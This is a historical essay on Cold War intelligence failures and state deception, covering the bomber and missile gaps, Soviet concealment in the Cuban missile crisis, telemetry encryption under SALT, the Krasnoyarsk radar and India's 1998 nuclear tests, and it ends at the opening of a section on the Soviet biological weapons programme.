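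Kaplan explains that the analysts arrived at such numbers by measuring the Bison factory in Moscow from German wartime photographs and assuming that it worked two shifts, that its output would rise as American aircraft plants' did, and that a second factory would follow. They also believed that the Soviet Union wanted to destroy a long list of American targets, which would take about 500 bombers, so they trusted evidence that pointed towards 500. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) calls this mirror-imaging. American analysts expected the Soviet Union to build a large fleet of intercontinental bombers because the United States had built one.

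CIA economists found the flaw by reading the aircraft's tail numbers. They saw numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building Bisons in batches of five, whereas the Air Force had assumed batches of ten. In July 1956 the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them, according to the web article *Metz, France*. The Air Force believed at the time that almost 100 existed. Ten Bisons flew over Red Square on May Day 1957, as the CIA's *1957 Soviet May Day Air Demonstration* (1957) shows, the same number as in the rehearsal two years before. By early 1959 most American analysts thought that production had fallen to about one a month, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

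### Khrushchev's missile claims

Concern about bombers faded partly because missiles were more frightening. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Both achievements were real. By December the American agencies were forecasting 100 deployed Soviet ICBMs by mid-1959 and as many as 500 by mid-1961. Kaplan argues that Air Force analysts had kept the old figure of 500 and changed the word "bombers" to "ICBMs".

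On 5 February 1959 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". Two years later it had four operational launchers. The first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, was a good space rocket but a poor weapon. It weighed about 230 tonnes, needed enormous support facilities and used a fuel that could not stay in its tanks for long. The Soviet leadership decided to build only a handful and wait for a better missile. American analysts did not know this, and because the SS-6 tests continued, they assumed a large force would follow.

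The table compares their forecasts, as given by Bird and Bird and by Garthoff, with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have.

| Date of estimate | Mid-1961, main forecast | Mid-1961, Air Force | Mid-1963, main forecast | Mid-1963, Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 | no separate figure | none | none |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 | 185 | 350 to 450 | 640 |
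| August 1960 | between 50 and 200 | about 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 | at least 120 | 150 to 300 | 550 |
| Actual launchers | 4 | 4 | 91 | 91 |

In June 1961, U.S. Army and Navy intelligence thought the Soviet Union had only "a few" missiles, which was the closest estimate. The U.S. Air Force forecast that the Soviet Union would have 1,450 missiles in 1966, a total the Soviets did not reach until 1971.

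The analysts disagreed because the same evidence supported both views. Soviet engineers fired very few ICBMs over a long stretch of 1958 and 1959. The CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the missile had problems, while the Air Force concluded that it worked and that the Soviets were already deploying it. By September 1960 an interagency group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, calculated that a force of 500 missiles might need up to half a million construction workers, and he found no trace of them. The Air Force answered that American collectors had not looked in the right places. This was hard to refute because the U-2 had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. On 1 May 1960 Soviet air defences shot down a U-2 on its way to two of the suspected sites, which ended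 the flights.

Corona satellite photographs settled the argument over the size of the Soviet missile force. The first successful mission, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. Corona's cameras showed much less detail than the U-2's, but they covered far more ground, which was necessary to rule out a large missile force hidden elsewhere. Over the following year photo-interpreters found that the suspected sites were either not missile sites or in an early stage of construction. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel who was spying for the CIA and the British, also told his handlers that Khrushchev was bluffing. According to *Mind-Sets and Missiles* (Absher 2009), his reports did not get the credit they deserved until Corona confirmed them. On 21 September 1961 the US intelligence agencies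 reduced their estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had.

Khrushchev's boast does not seem to have raised the forecasts. CIA analysts accepted the claim of mass production as fact in June 1959, but the figure of 500 was already eighteen months old. In the next full estimate, in February 1960, the agencies cut their forecast for mid-1961 by more than half. Soviet spokesmen had been exaggerating since January 1957, so their exaggerations may have contributed to the original figure, though Kaplan's explanation does not require them.

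Secrecy probably did more than Khrushchev's boasting to inflate American estimates of Soviet strength. Soviet police kept foreigners out of most of the country, and for most of the 1950s Western services had no agent with access to the missile programme, so American analysts relied on assumptions. Garthoff, who worked on such estimates himself, writes that they considered it safer to overestimate than to underestimate. Institutional interests also affected the estimates. A large Soviet missile force would justify a large American one, which the Air Force would control, and the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, produced the lowest figures. All three services heard the same Khrushchev speeches, so his bluff cannot explain why they disagreed. The bomber gap was therefore mostly an American mistake, and the missile gap was a similar mistake that Khrushchev encouraged.

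The bluff also hurt Khrushchev, because the American government reacted to the apparent Soviet lead by starting or speeding up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. By 1961, and perhaps as early as 1959, the United States was actually ahead.

### Planning Operation Anadyr

Khrushchev did have medium-range missiles, as Clark (2021) points out in *Soviet Deception and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, but they could not reach the United States from Soviet territory. Cuba, whose revolutionary government was a Soviet ally, lies about 145 kilometres from the American coast. An SS-4, with a range of 2,000 kilometres or slightly more, could hit Washington from there. In the spring of 1962 Khrushchev decided to send SS-4s and the longer-range SS-5s to the island.

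The deployment had to stay secret for only a few months. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Yesin, 2013), the Soviet leadership expected the US Navy to stop the ships if it knew what they carried. Yesin, who went to Cuba as a young missile officer and later became chief of staff of the missile forces, writes that Khrushchev intended to visit Cuba in November, sign a military agreement with Fidel Castro and reveal missiles that were ready to fire. The Cubans suggested announcing the deployment earlier to avoid an American overreaction, but Khrushchev refused.

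The General Staff at first assigned only five officers to the planning, four generals and a colonel, and they used no typists. According to Hansen (2002), in *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a colonel with good penmanship wrote out the proposal, and the plan was still handwritten when Khrushchev approved it on 7 July. From May to October, officers carried all messages about the operation by hand and sent none by radio or telegraph, even in code. These rules protected the plan from signals interception and limited the number of people in Moscow who could betray it. Hansen takes many such details from General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the operation and had some reason to make it look clever, but the general outline also appears in American and Cuban accounts.

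The planners gave the operation an Arctic cover story, aimed mainly at human sources, including talkative Soviet soldiers. They named it Anadyr, after a river in far north-eastern Siberia. Officers told the troops they were going somewhere cold and issued many of them with skis, felt boots and fleece-lined parkas. Missile engineers heard that they would be taking ICBMs to the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. The story worked so well that one general, once in Cuba, asked Gribkov why he had brought winter clothing. Gribkov told him tropical kit might have given the operation away.

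The officers who flew ahead needed a different cover story, because Cubans and foreign diplomats would see them arrive. Marshal Biryuzov, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, landed in Havana on 29 May as "Engineer Petrov", with a delegation of agricultural experts. In July another 67 specialists came posing as machine operators, irrigation engineers and farming advisers. Most knew nothing about these jobs, and their superiors urged them to learn the basics from the few real experts travelling with them. Hansen thinks this story would not have survived questioning, but nobody seems to have questioned them.

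### Moving an army by sea

The Soviets had to hide the shipments from American aircraft, Turkish pilots and anyone monitoring maritime radio. Crews loaded the missiles at night, in ports closed to Westerners. They boarded up some weapons so that they looked like part of the ship, and put metal sheets round crated missiles to defeat infrared cameras. Tractors, harvesters and ordinary trucks stood on the top deck, where reconnaissance aircraft would photograph them. The troops stayed below under covered hatches, in temperatures of nearly 50 degrees Celsius, and came up for air in small groups at night.

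The captains did not know where they were going. Each received a sealed envelope containing a second envelope, to be opened at a set point in the Atlantic in the presence of a KGB officer, so until then he could not reveal the destination to a port official or over the radio. On leaving the Black Sea, ships declared false cargoes and tonnages, and often gave Conakry, in Guinea, as their destination, to mislead anyone who read shipping records or intercepted messages. Local pilots normally came aboard at the Turkish straits, but the crews lowered parcels of vodka, brandy and caviar to them instead of letting them board.

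Unloading in Cuba followed the same pattern as loading. Dockers unloaded anything that looked like farm machinery by day and the weapons at night. At the port of Mariel the Soviets built a cinder-block wall around the docks, and everyone living within about a mile had to leave. Soldiers came ashore in civilian clothes. Their escorts wore Cuban uniforms and gave orders on the road only in Spanish. Units in the field kept radio silence apart from very short tests.

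Soviet diplomats meanwhile lied directly to the American leadership. In September Ambassador Dobrynin assured Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, that no offensive weapons would go to Cuba, and he repeated this to two other American officials that week. In July Colonel Bolshakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer in Washington, had asked that American planes stop flying over Soviet ships, to improve relations. His request was denial through diplomacy, since it could have ended the surveillance without the Soviets having to hide anything from the planes.

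One deception measure used true information. Cuban refugees had been reporting missiles on the island for years, usually wrongly, and the CIA had learned to distrust them. According to Hansen, the planners exploited this distrust by passing accurate details of the deployment to émigré groups and newspapers in Miami. Cuban censors had also held back some 17,000 letters that mentioned Soviet troops or missiles, and in late September they let these through. This was reflexive control, in that the planners exploited the CIA's own method of screening reports, which made accurate information less credible when it came from an émigré.

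This part of the story is less certain than Hansen's account suggests. It rests mainly on an article by Domingo Amuchastegui, a former Cuban intelligence officer, and Hansen warns that no other such officer had published an account. The release of the letters may have been a deliberate plan, or Amuchastegui may have described something simpler as a plan. The CIA would have received many unreliable reports either way. According to Clark, there were about 3,500 reports about missiles in Cuba, mostly from refugees. John McCone, the director of central intelligence, later judged that six were accurate. A few more true reports would have made little difference to an analyst with that many to read.

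### What American intelligence noticed

By late August 1962, the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had counted 57 voyages to Cuba in little more than a month. It had also detected some of the false declarations, because some ships reported far less cargo than they could carry and others arrived in Cuba after announcing a different destination. Cuban port officials discussed unloading at night and mentioned tanks. The measures meant to hide the cargo had given American analysts a pattern they could recognize. The intercepts showed that the Soviet Union was hiding something military, but not what it was. Kennedy's government accepted that Cuba was entitled to defensive weapons.

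On 19 September the agencies issued a special national intelligence estimate judging that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. Absher, then a junior analyst who helped draft it, writes that the Soviet Union had never based such missiles outside its own territory and the Warsaw Pact, and that the agencies thought Khrushchev would not risk the American response. Yesin has since disclosed that the Soviet Union secretly stationed missile batteries with 12 launchers in East Germany for six months in 1959. East Germany belonged to the Warsaw Pact, so this does not strictly contradict the analysts, but it does show that Khrushchev was already prepared to send nuclear missiles abroad in secret.

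Sherman Kent, who was responsible for the estimate, later argued that no analyst can foresee when an enemy "is about to make a dramatically wrong decision". This is a fair defence of part of the estimate, because the analysts were right that Washington would react strongly and Khrushchev was wrong to think otherwise. But they had good evidence that the Soviets were working hard to conceal cargo, and relied instead on their idea of what a sensible Soviet leader would do.

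McCone disagreed with his analysts. He suspected that the Soviet anti-aircraft missiles appearing in Cuba were there to protect something more valuable, and he cabled warnings from his honeymoon in France while the analysts were finishing the estimate. He had no proof, but he was reasoning from the purpose of the visible weapons, while his analysts relied on Khrushchev's past behavior.

### The discovery

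The first SS-4s reached Mariel on 8 September. For the next five weeks, no U-2 flew directly over the part of western Cuba where soldiers were setting them up. Absher attributes the gap to American officials, who kept the planes away from the island's interior because they feared that an anti-aircraft missile would shoot one down just before the November congressional elections. The anti-aircraft missiles therefore prevented observation without being fired, which probably protected the deployment more than any of the disguises did.

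Several pieces of evidence brought the U-2 back. In mid-September American analysts noted the *Poltava*, a freighter with unusually large hatches, of a class the Soviets tended to use to carry ballistic missiles. On 28 September an aircraft photographed crates on the deck of the *Kasimov* that matched those used for Il-28 bombers. Despite the effort to discredit human sources, a CIA agent on the island helped guide the plane by supplying information pointing to a particular area in the west. McCone pressed for a flight, and the president approved one. Clark gives more weight to the ships and Absher to McCone and the agent, but the accounts are compatible, because McCone needed evidence to make his case.

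On 14 October Major Richard Heyser took 928 photographs around San Cristóbal in six minutes. The next day photo-interpreters were able to identify an SS-4 site because Soviet units had laid it out as they did at home. An SS-4 crew needed its launch pad, erector and transport cart in a straight line to raise the missile, and the interpreters had seen this arrangement in U-2 and Corona photographs of the Soviet Union. They also had the missile's operating manual, which Penkovsky had photographed. With it they could tell Kennedy how long he had before each site was ready to fire.

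Camouflage at the sites was poor. Yesin blames the small group of planners, none of whom was a missile specialist. They assumed standard equipment would do, so the units brought nets made for Russian conifer forests and had to use them among palm trees standing 10 to 20 metres apart. The troops also had too little digging machinery and were working 16 to 18 hours a day in heavy rain to meet a deadline of 1 November. Hansen is harsher, writing that the crews made no attempt to hide the missiles from the air until Kennedy announced the discovery on 22 October. They then stretched nets and tarpaulins over the equipment and daubed them with mud.

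Yesin believes that missile specialists could have hidden the sites much better. But according to Hansen, Biryuzov had taken missile construction specialists to Cuba in May to find out whether secrecy was possible, and he reported that it was. Sharaf Rashidov, the party official who headed the delegation, claimed that the missiles would blend in with the palms. Another Soviet leader, Anastas Mikoyan, thought Biryuzov a fool. The planning therefore suffered less from a lack of experts than from Biryuzov telling Khrushchev what he wanted to hear. The sites were also too large for better nets to hide. Each had concrete slabs, several buildings, fuel trucks and hundreds of metres of thick cable.

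Secrecy caused some of the trouble. The General Staff forgot to give the arriving ships passwords for the Cubans who met them, and one captain went back out to sea rather than let a Cuban patrol crew aboard. The long trailers that carried missiles through villages at night knocked down telephone poles and mailboxes, and soldiers had to move or demolish a peasant's house when a trailer could not get around a corner.

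### How much the deception achieved

The Soviet Union hid what it was shipping much better than the fact that it was shipping something. By late October it had about 41,900 troops in Cuba, roughly four times as many as American intelligence thought. Gribkov boasted that the Americans understood neither the shipping nor the troops' mission until nearly all the men were in position. His claim is broadly true, although analysts had known for weeks about a large military build-up.

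The missiles stayed hidden for five weeks after the first ones arrived in Cuba, but none was ready to fire when the U-2 found them. Even in late October, only about half of the 36 SS-4s were ready for fuelling, which took 18 hours, and the crews had not programmed any of them for flight. Yesin writes that the Americans had found five of the six missile units by 27 October. If he is right, an air strike on the known sites would have left one unit able to retaliate.

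The warheads were the best-kept secret. The *Indigirka* delivered the first of them on 4 October, and one source that Hansen cites puts its cargo at 99 nuclear charges. Some of the nuclear weapons in Cuba were tactical, meant for use against an invading army. By the usual account, American officials learned about these only in 1992, when Gribkov described them at a conference in Havana. But Absher writes that Khrushchev announced their withdrawal in November 1962, which is hard to reconcile with the Americans' surprise at the conference. In any case, the tactical weapons were on the island in October while the United States was preparing to invade. Hiding them successfully was dangerous for both sides, because they could not deter the United States from invading if it did not know about them.

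In February 1963 the president's intelligence advisers called the affair a "near-total intelligence surprise". Their report did not mention deception. Hansen thinks analysts trained to look for it could have uncovered the missiles well before Heyser's flight. That seems optimistic. Better analysts might have made more of the false declarations and pressed earlier for photographs, but the flights stopped because policymakers feared losing a plane, and even McCone, who ran the CIA, needed weeks to change their minds.

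The deception failed in its immediate political aim. Khrushchev needed the missiles to be operational before Kennedy knew about them, but Kennedy found out in time to blockade the island and threaten an attack. The lies made Khrushchev's position worse. On 17 October, two days after American analysts had identified the missiles in Cuba, Bolshakov was still passing on Khrushchev's promise that no such missiles would be sent there.

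Khrushchev gained something from the deployment. When he agreed on 28 October to remove the missiles, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately said he would withdraw American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Yesin thinks the main purpose was always to defend Cuba, which would make the result a partial success. But he also lists concessions over West Berlin among the aims, and Khrushchev won none. Absher thinks the threat of imminent American military action forced Khrushchev to give way. Khrushchev won his concessions by bargaining over missiles that Kennedy already knew about, so hiding the missiles did little to secure them.

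## Soviet missile tests and India's 1998 nuclear tests: hiding from known sensors

The Soviet crews in Cuba apparently did not know that the layout of their missile sites would reveal them to American photo-interpreters. A sensor becomes less useful as the people it is used against learn what it can detect and when. The Soviet Union had good opportunities to learn this in the 1970s, when it signed arms treaties that both sides policed with satellites and radio receivers. India had an opportunity in 1995, when the United States confronted it with evidence that it was preparing a nuclear test.

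### How a target learns what a sensor sees

The easiest thing to learn about a photographic satellite is when it will pass overhead. In low orbit it circles the earth in about ninety minutes, and anyone who has tracked it can calculate its path days ahead. Workers at a test site can move vehicles under cover before it arrives and bring them out after it has gone. The satellite can change its orbit, but only until its fuel runs out. Mihalka (1982), in *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981*, cites press reports of a Soviet warning system that stopped missiles and radars from transmitting when Western satellites came within range. The same reports mention covered railway sidings, tunnels for submarines, and night tests of the SS-16 missile.

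Learning which signatures the other side looks for is harder. Spies can help. In the 1970s two Americans, William Kampiles and Christopher Boyce, sold secrets about reconnaissance satellites to Soviet agents. An opponent's complaints can also help. From the early 1970s American and Soviet officials discussed suspected treaty violations in the joint Standing Consultative Commission, and an American who described a violation there also revealed that the United States could detect it.

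Mihalka suspects that some Soviet violations were experiments to see what the Americans would notice. Soviet officials told the commission that they had dismantled some surplus launchers at Sary Shagan, a test range for anti-missile weapons, but American intelligence knew that several were only partly dismantled. Soviet crews also used the radar of an anti-aircraft missile to track ballistic missiles in 1973 and 1974, and stopped soon afterwards. A photograph does not show what a radar is tracking, so by complaining the Americans would have revealed to Moscow that they were using other sensors too.

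The men at Sary Shagan may simply have done a careless job, and the radar tests may have stopped because they had served their purpose. But an American complaint revealed the same information whatever the motive for the violation. American officials therefore had to choose between letting a violation stand and making the next one harder to detect by objecting.

### Telemetry and the treaty rules

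Telemetry is the stream of measurements that a test missile radios to the ground during flight. Engineers need it because the missile usually doesn't survive the test, but anyone else with a suitable receiver in range can record the signal. The National Security Agency took charge of American telemetry interception in 1959, and one of the main listening posts was on Shemya, an Alaskan island, according to The Space Review. *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (Bernard, 2016), the agency's official history, describes these recordings as a critical source on missiles still under development.

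The CIA's *Telemetry Analysis* describes how analysts worked out what each trace in the unlabelled recordings measured. They knew from American rockets that a liquid-fuelled missile would transmit its acceleration, the pressure in its combustion chamber, the pressures on either side of its fuel pumps, and the speed of its turbine. They looked for traces that might be these readings and tested each guess against the laws of physics. An accelerometer on a rocket, for example, measures thrust divided by mass. If the thrust stays constant while the fuel burns, the reading climbs steadily, then drops almost to zero when the engine stops. If the reading doubles during such a burn, the missile has lost half its mass. By combining such results, analysts could estimate a missile's weight and how heavy a payload it could carry, which they could not learn from photographs alone.

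The 1972 SALT I agreements, the first strategic arms agreements between the two countries, depended on this kind of evidence. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement limited missile launchers. Neither let inspectors into the other country, so each side relied on its "national technical means", a diplomatic phrase for its own satellites and other remote sensors. Both governments promised not to interfere with these sensors or use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification", in the words of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I Text*. But the ban exempted current practices in construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul. The Soviet Union had begun most of its covering and camouflage before 1972, so it could argue that the ban did not apply. Cyrus Vance, the American secretary of state, later told Congress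 that Soviet concealment had grown substantially in 1974 and had stopped expanding after 1975.

The SALT I article on concealment did not mention telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test, and Soviet engineers encrypted some of it. American officials complained in the Standing Consultative Commission. *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, held in the CIA's reading room, reported that the Soviets encrypted data from a test of the SS-18, their heaviest missile, in December 1978, while Secretary of State Cyrus Vance was negotiating SALT II.

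SALT II, signed in June 1979, compromised on telemetry encryption. The treaty text, published by the American Presidency Project as *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), let each side transmit its telemetry however it liked, "including its encryption", but barred it from deliberately denying information "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance". Edward Rowny, who represented the American Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks, calls this a "Catch 22" in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*. To prove a breach, the Americans had to show that they needed the hidden readings, although they could not read them. If they named the readings they needed, Soviet engineers would learn which ones to hide.

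This mattered because SALT II allowed each side only one new type of light intercontinental missile. A missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (roughly, its payload) differed by more than five per cent from those of an existing type. A satellite might measure the length, but checking the weights that precisely required telemetry. In the 1980s the Soviets encrypted data from tests of three new missiles. A secret American compliance report, described in a newspaper article that the CIA has released, concluded that no other normally available source could replace the data and that the Soviets must know this. The United States never ratified SALT II. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, when Ronald Reagan abandoned the treaty's limits in 1986, he cited Soviet violations that included encryption and a missile his government considered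 a second new type.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 took a simpler approach. Its *Protocol on Telemetric Information* required a country that tested a missile to give the other side tapes of the telemetry within 50 days of the flight. The Americans no longer had to argue about which readings they needed, and they could compare the tapes with whatever their own stations had picked up. Each side knew exactly what the other was looking at, but this did no harm because both had agreed to share the data.

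### The dispute over missile accuracy

Encrypting telemetry is a form of denial, and the country monitoring the test can tell that it is happening. A cleverer Soviet programme would have left the telemetry readable and made the test itself misleading. Some American analysts came to believe that Moscow had done this to hide how accurate its missiles were.

Accuracy mattered because American land-based missiles were in hardened silos that could survive a near miss. In 1974 the Soviet Union began deploying missiles that each carried several warheads, and it was soon adding about 500 warheads a year, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). If the warheads were accurate enough, a Soviet first strike might destroy most of the American silos.

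In a 1980 chapter that Mihalka quotes and criticises, William Harris argued that during the 1960s the Soviets had learned how Americans estimated missile accuracy and had introduced a systematic error into their flight tests to mislead them. Suppose a missile's warheads normally land about 300 metres from the aim point, and engineers deliberately shift every test shot 900 metres to one side. An analyst who takes the whole error for accident will estimate a typical miss of √(300² + 900²), or about 950 metres, three times the true figure. In a war the crews would leave out the shift. The deception was conceivable because Moscow did not announce the targets of its test missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* notes that outsiders could not measure accuracy precisely without knowing the targets.

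Harris's main evidence was the SS-9, a very large missile of the 1960s. The American defence secretary, Harold Brown, had said that the Soviets always aimed it at the underground control centres of the American missile force. Harris reasoned that they would not have chosen such hard targets if the missile were as inaccurate as the Americans had thought. He also quoted an article reporting that some CIA officers had come to suspect several Soviet agents whom the FBI had recruited in New York, and had tentatively concluded that the agents' accounts of Soviet difficulties with guidance systems were disinformation. Finally, Harris thought that Soviet satellite experiments in the mid-1960s pointed to a better guidance method than the Americans had allowed for.

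Mihalka replied that with enough tests a systematic error would show up, even if analysts could not explain it. That is true of a constant shift, but engineers could have varied the shift between tests. He argued more convincingly that a government that wanted its missiles to frighten the United States had little reason to make them look inaccurate. Soviet leaders complained in 1965 that the West was underrating their missiles, and Soviet marshals boasted of "super-sniper accuracy". In 1967 an East German newspaper wrote that Soviet missiles landed within 160 metres of their targets, compared with 2,000 metres in 1960.

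Harris could have answered that American analysts had stopped believing Soviet boasts after Khrushchev's missile bluff, so Moscow could boast in public and still mislead the people who studied the test data. This is possible, but his evidence is weak. The SS-9 carried an enormous warhead, and the distance at which a blast can crush a given target grows with the cube root of its power, so a warhead eight times as powerful can miss by twice as much. The choice of target therefore does not prove that the missile was accurate. If the agents were lying, that shows that the KGB spread stories about guidance, but not that engineers falsified flight tests.

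Mihalka believed that Moscow had practised deception systematically since 1955, but he found this particular claim hard to reconcile with Soviet behaviour. He also admitted that little evidence directly connects Soviet missile deployments to any deception programme. Harris inferred a Soviet plan from an American error, but American analysts had made a large error about the missile gap a few years earlier with very little Soviet help.

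### The Krasnoyarsk radar

A radar thirty storeys high is difficult to hide, so in this case the Soviet government relied on a cover story. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards. A large radar in the interior might guide interceptors towards incoming warheads (battle management). In July 1988 Colin Powell, the national security adviser, sent Reagan a staff paper explaining the purpose of the rule (printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*). Such radars take years to build, so a country that started one in the wrong place would reveal years in advance that it was preparing a nationwide defence.

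The Soviet Union had a gap in its early-warning coverage to the north-east. The treaty permitted a radar near Norilsk, in the far north, but the weather there was terrible and there was nothing to support a big construction project. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) draws on the account of two Soviet arms control experts, Savel'yev and Detinov, who write that the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff chose a cheaper inland site near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Officials would say that the radar was for tracking objects in space, a claim Krepon calls not entirely false.

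An American satellite first detected the Krasnoyarsk radar in July 1983, when it had been under construction for several years. The Los Angeles Times attributes the late detection to cloud and the long Arctic night. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Krasnoyarsk is at about the same latitude as Moscow and construction had continued through several summers. American analysts may have been searching along the Soviet borders, where the treaty required such radars to be.

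The cover story convinced hardly anyone. American officials rejected it, as did prominent supporters of arms control such as Robert McNamara and George Kennan. Soviet officials did not believe it either. Katayev (1986), of the Communist Party's Central Committee staff, acknowledged in a December note that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced across Soviet territory. He added that the Americans had heard the space-tracking explanation many times and disputed it.

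Many Americans who recognized the lie still misjudged the radar's purpose. Twenty senators wrote to Reagan that it was probably meant for battle management, because it was powerful, close to missile bases, and so far inland that it lost at least six minutes of warning time. CIA analysts had correctly concluded in June 1986 that it was an early-warning radar that the Soviets had put in the wrong place to save money and be near transport, according to *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010). But the government did not declassify their paper until 2000.

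In September 1987 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, an adviser to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, got permission to show the radar site to members of Congress, who came back with more than 1,000 photographs. Gorbachev stopped construction that October. A month later six senior officials, including the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, proposed trading the radar for concessions on American radars in Greenland and Britain. In their memorandum, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, now in the National Security Archive, they suggested dismantling the radar as a last resort if the United States promised to stay in the treaty for ten years. In July 1988 a Soviet spokesman was still telling reporters that the radar tracked space objects.

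On 23 October 1989 Shevardnadze finally conceded that the radar was "a clear violation", in the words of the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990). He said that the leadership had needed time to learn the truth. Hoffman doubts this because Shevardnadze had signed the memorandum two years earlier. Demolition began in 1990. The Soviet Union had chosen the inland site to save money, but the choice led to years of trouble in the arms talks and the loss of the radar.

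Hoffman also describes a case where secrecy made the Soviet Union look more dangerous than it was. In 1985 the Pentagon claimed that Sary Shagan had two lasers able to attack satellites, and illustrated the claim with a drawing of a beam coming out of a dome. Velikhov proposed inviting Americans to look. The Central Committee refused in February 1987, after its staff warned that visitors would notice how old the equipment was. When Velikhov took a group there in 1989, the American physicist Frank von Hippel found lasers no better than ordinary industrial ones. The Pentagon had seen the buildings in satellite images but had guessed badly about what was inside.

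### India, 1995 and 1998

In May 1998 India exploded several nuclear devices under the desert at Pokhran, and the American government learned of the first tests only afterward. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* quotes Phyllis Oakley, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, as saying, "We were all wrong." The surprise was especially embarrassing because American agencies had caught India preparing a test at the same place less than three years earlier.

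In late 1995 American intelligence detected India's preparations for a nuclear test, and American diplomats protested. India did not test. The Congressional Research Service notes that many observers credit the protest, but that it may also have shown the Indians what American intelligence could detect. Retired Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the official inquiry in 1998, said at a press briefing published by the CIA (1998) that the United States had probably averted a test, and that disclosures by its ambassador and the press had given the Indians some idea of what they needed to hide. He still defended the decision to protest, on the grounds that intelligence is useless if it is never shared outside the agency.

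India hid its 1998 preparations partly by avoiding the signatures it had learned the Americans relied on. It also restricted knowledge of the plan to a few senior people. India had developed its programme without copying another country's, so analysts had fewer familiar patterns to look for. Indian officials assured the Americans that no test was coming and that the government would first set up a National Security Council. Some of these officials may have believed this, since Jeremiah found evidence that some leaders did not know about the plan.

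When a reporter asked whether India had practised deception, Jeremiah answered only that the Indians had "an effective denial activity". He also doubted reports that they had staged preparations for missile tests as a diversion. If officials who knew the plan gave assurances that there would be no test, that was deception by the usual definition, but he may have had diplomatic reasons for avoiding the word.

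His review found many problems in American intelligence. Satellites and other collectors concentrated on hostile states and on regions where American troops were deployed, which left less coverage of India. The agencies did not coordinate well enough to follow up each other's leads. Human sources were scarce everywhere, so Washington depended heavily on satellites, the channel that India had just learned about. The agencies also collected more images than their staff could study, and only one analyst was regularly assigned to the task.

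Jeremiah's team had ten analysts review the old material for about five days, and with hindsight they could piece together signs that something might be happening. But there had been activity at Pokhran on and off since the early 1990s, so an analyst in May 1998 would have had to notice that the activity of the last few days was unusual. Pakistani politicians said that they had warned Washington explicitly. "Since about 1974, I think," Jeremiah replied. Pakistan was India's rival and had predicted an Indian test for so long that its warnings were easy to ignore, even when they were right.

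Jeremiah was most critical of how Americans thought about India. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party that came to power in March 1998, had openly stated its nuclear aims. American officials assumed that it would behave like a Western party and drop an awkward promise once in office, and they could not see why India would risk its economic gains. But the BJP meant what it said and had reason to hurry, because its previous government had lasted only 13 days. He recommended bringing in outside experts at such turning points and having some analysts argue for a different conclusion from the same evidence.

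When asked how much of the surprise was American failure and how much was Indian success, Jeremiah said "About equal." The Federation of American Scientists (1998) was harsher on the analysts. It accepted that Indian concealment could defeat intelligence collection, but argued that analysts should still have seen that a test had become more likely and that India would try to hide it.

India's first test, in 1974, also surprised the Americans, long before the protest of 1995 could have shown India what to hide. *An Examination of the Intelligence Community's Performance Before the Indian Nuclear Test* (1974), the Intelligence Community Staff's official post-mortem, put much of the blame on the low priority that American agencies gave to the Indian programme. American inattention could therefore cause a surprise even if India did little new to hide its work. But the agencies did find the preparations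 in 1995, and nothing in Jeremiah's briefing suggests that they understood Indian politics any better then than in 1998. Better concealment is therefore the most likely reason that they saw less in 1998.

Jeremiah's even split between the two causes therefore seems about right. India's skill at concealment removed most of the photographic warning, but the BJP's programme was public, and an analyst who took it seriously would have had good reason to ask for more coverage of Pokhran. Even so, Jeremiah doubted that a warning would have stopped the tests this time, because the new government was determined to go ahead.

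## The Soviet biological weapons programme: secret work inside civilian industry

American photo-interpreters recognised the missile sites in Cuba because their layout had only one likely use. The Soviet biological weapons programme left much less visible evidence of its purpose. Because the Soviet government could not hide the programme's buildings, it concealed what they were for. Many stood in plain view under the names of civilian institutes, and their staff and equipment resembled those of a vaccine manufacturer.

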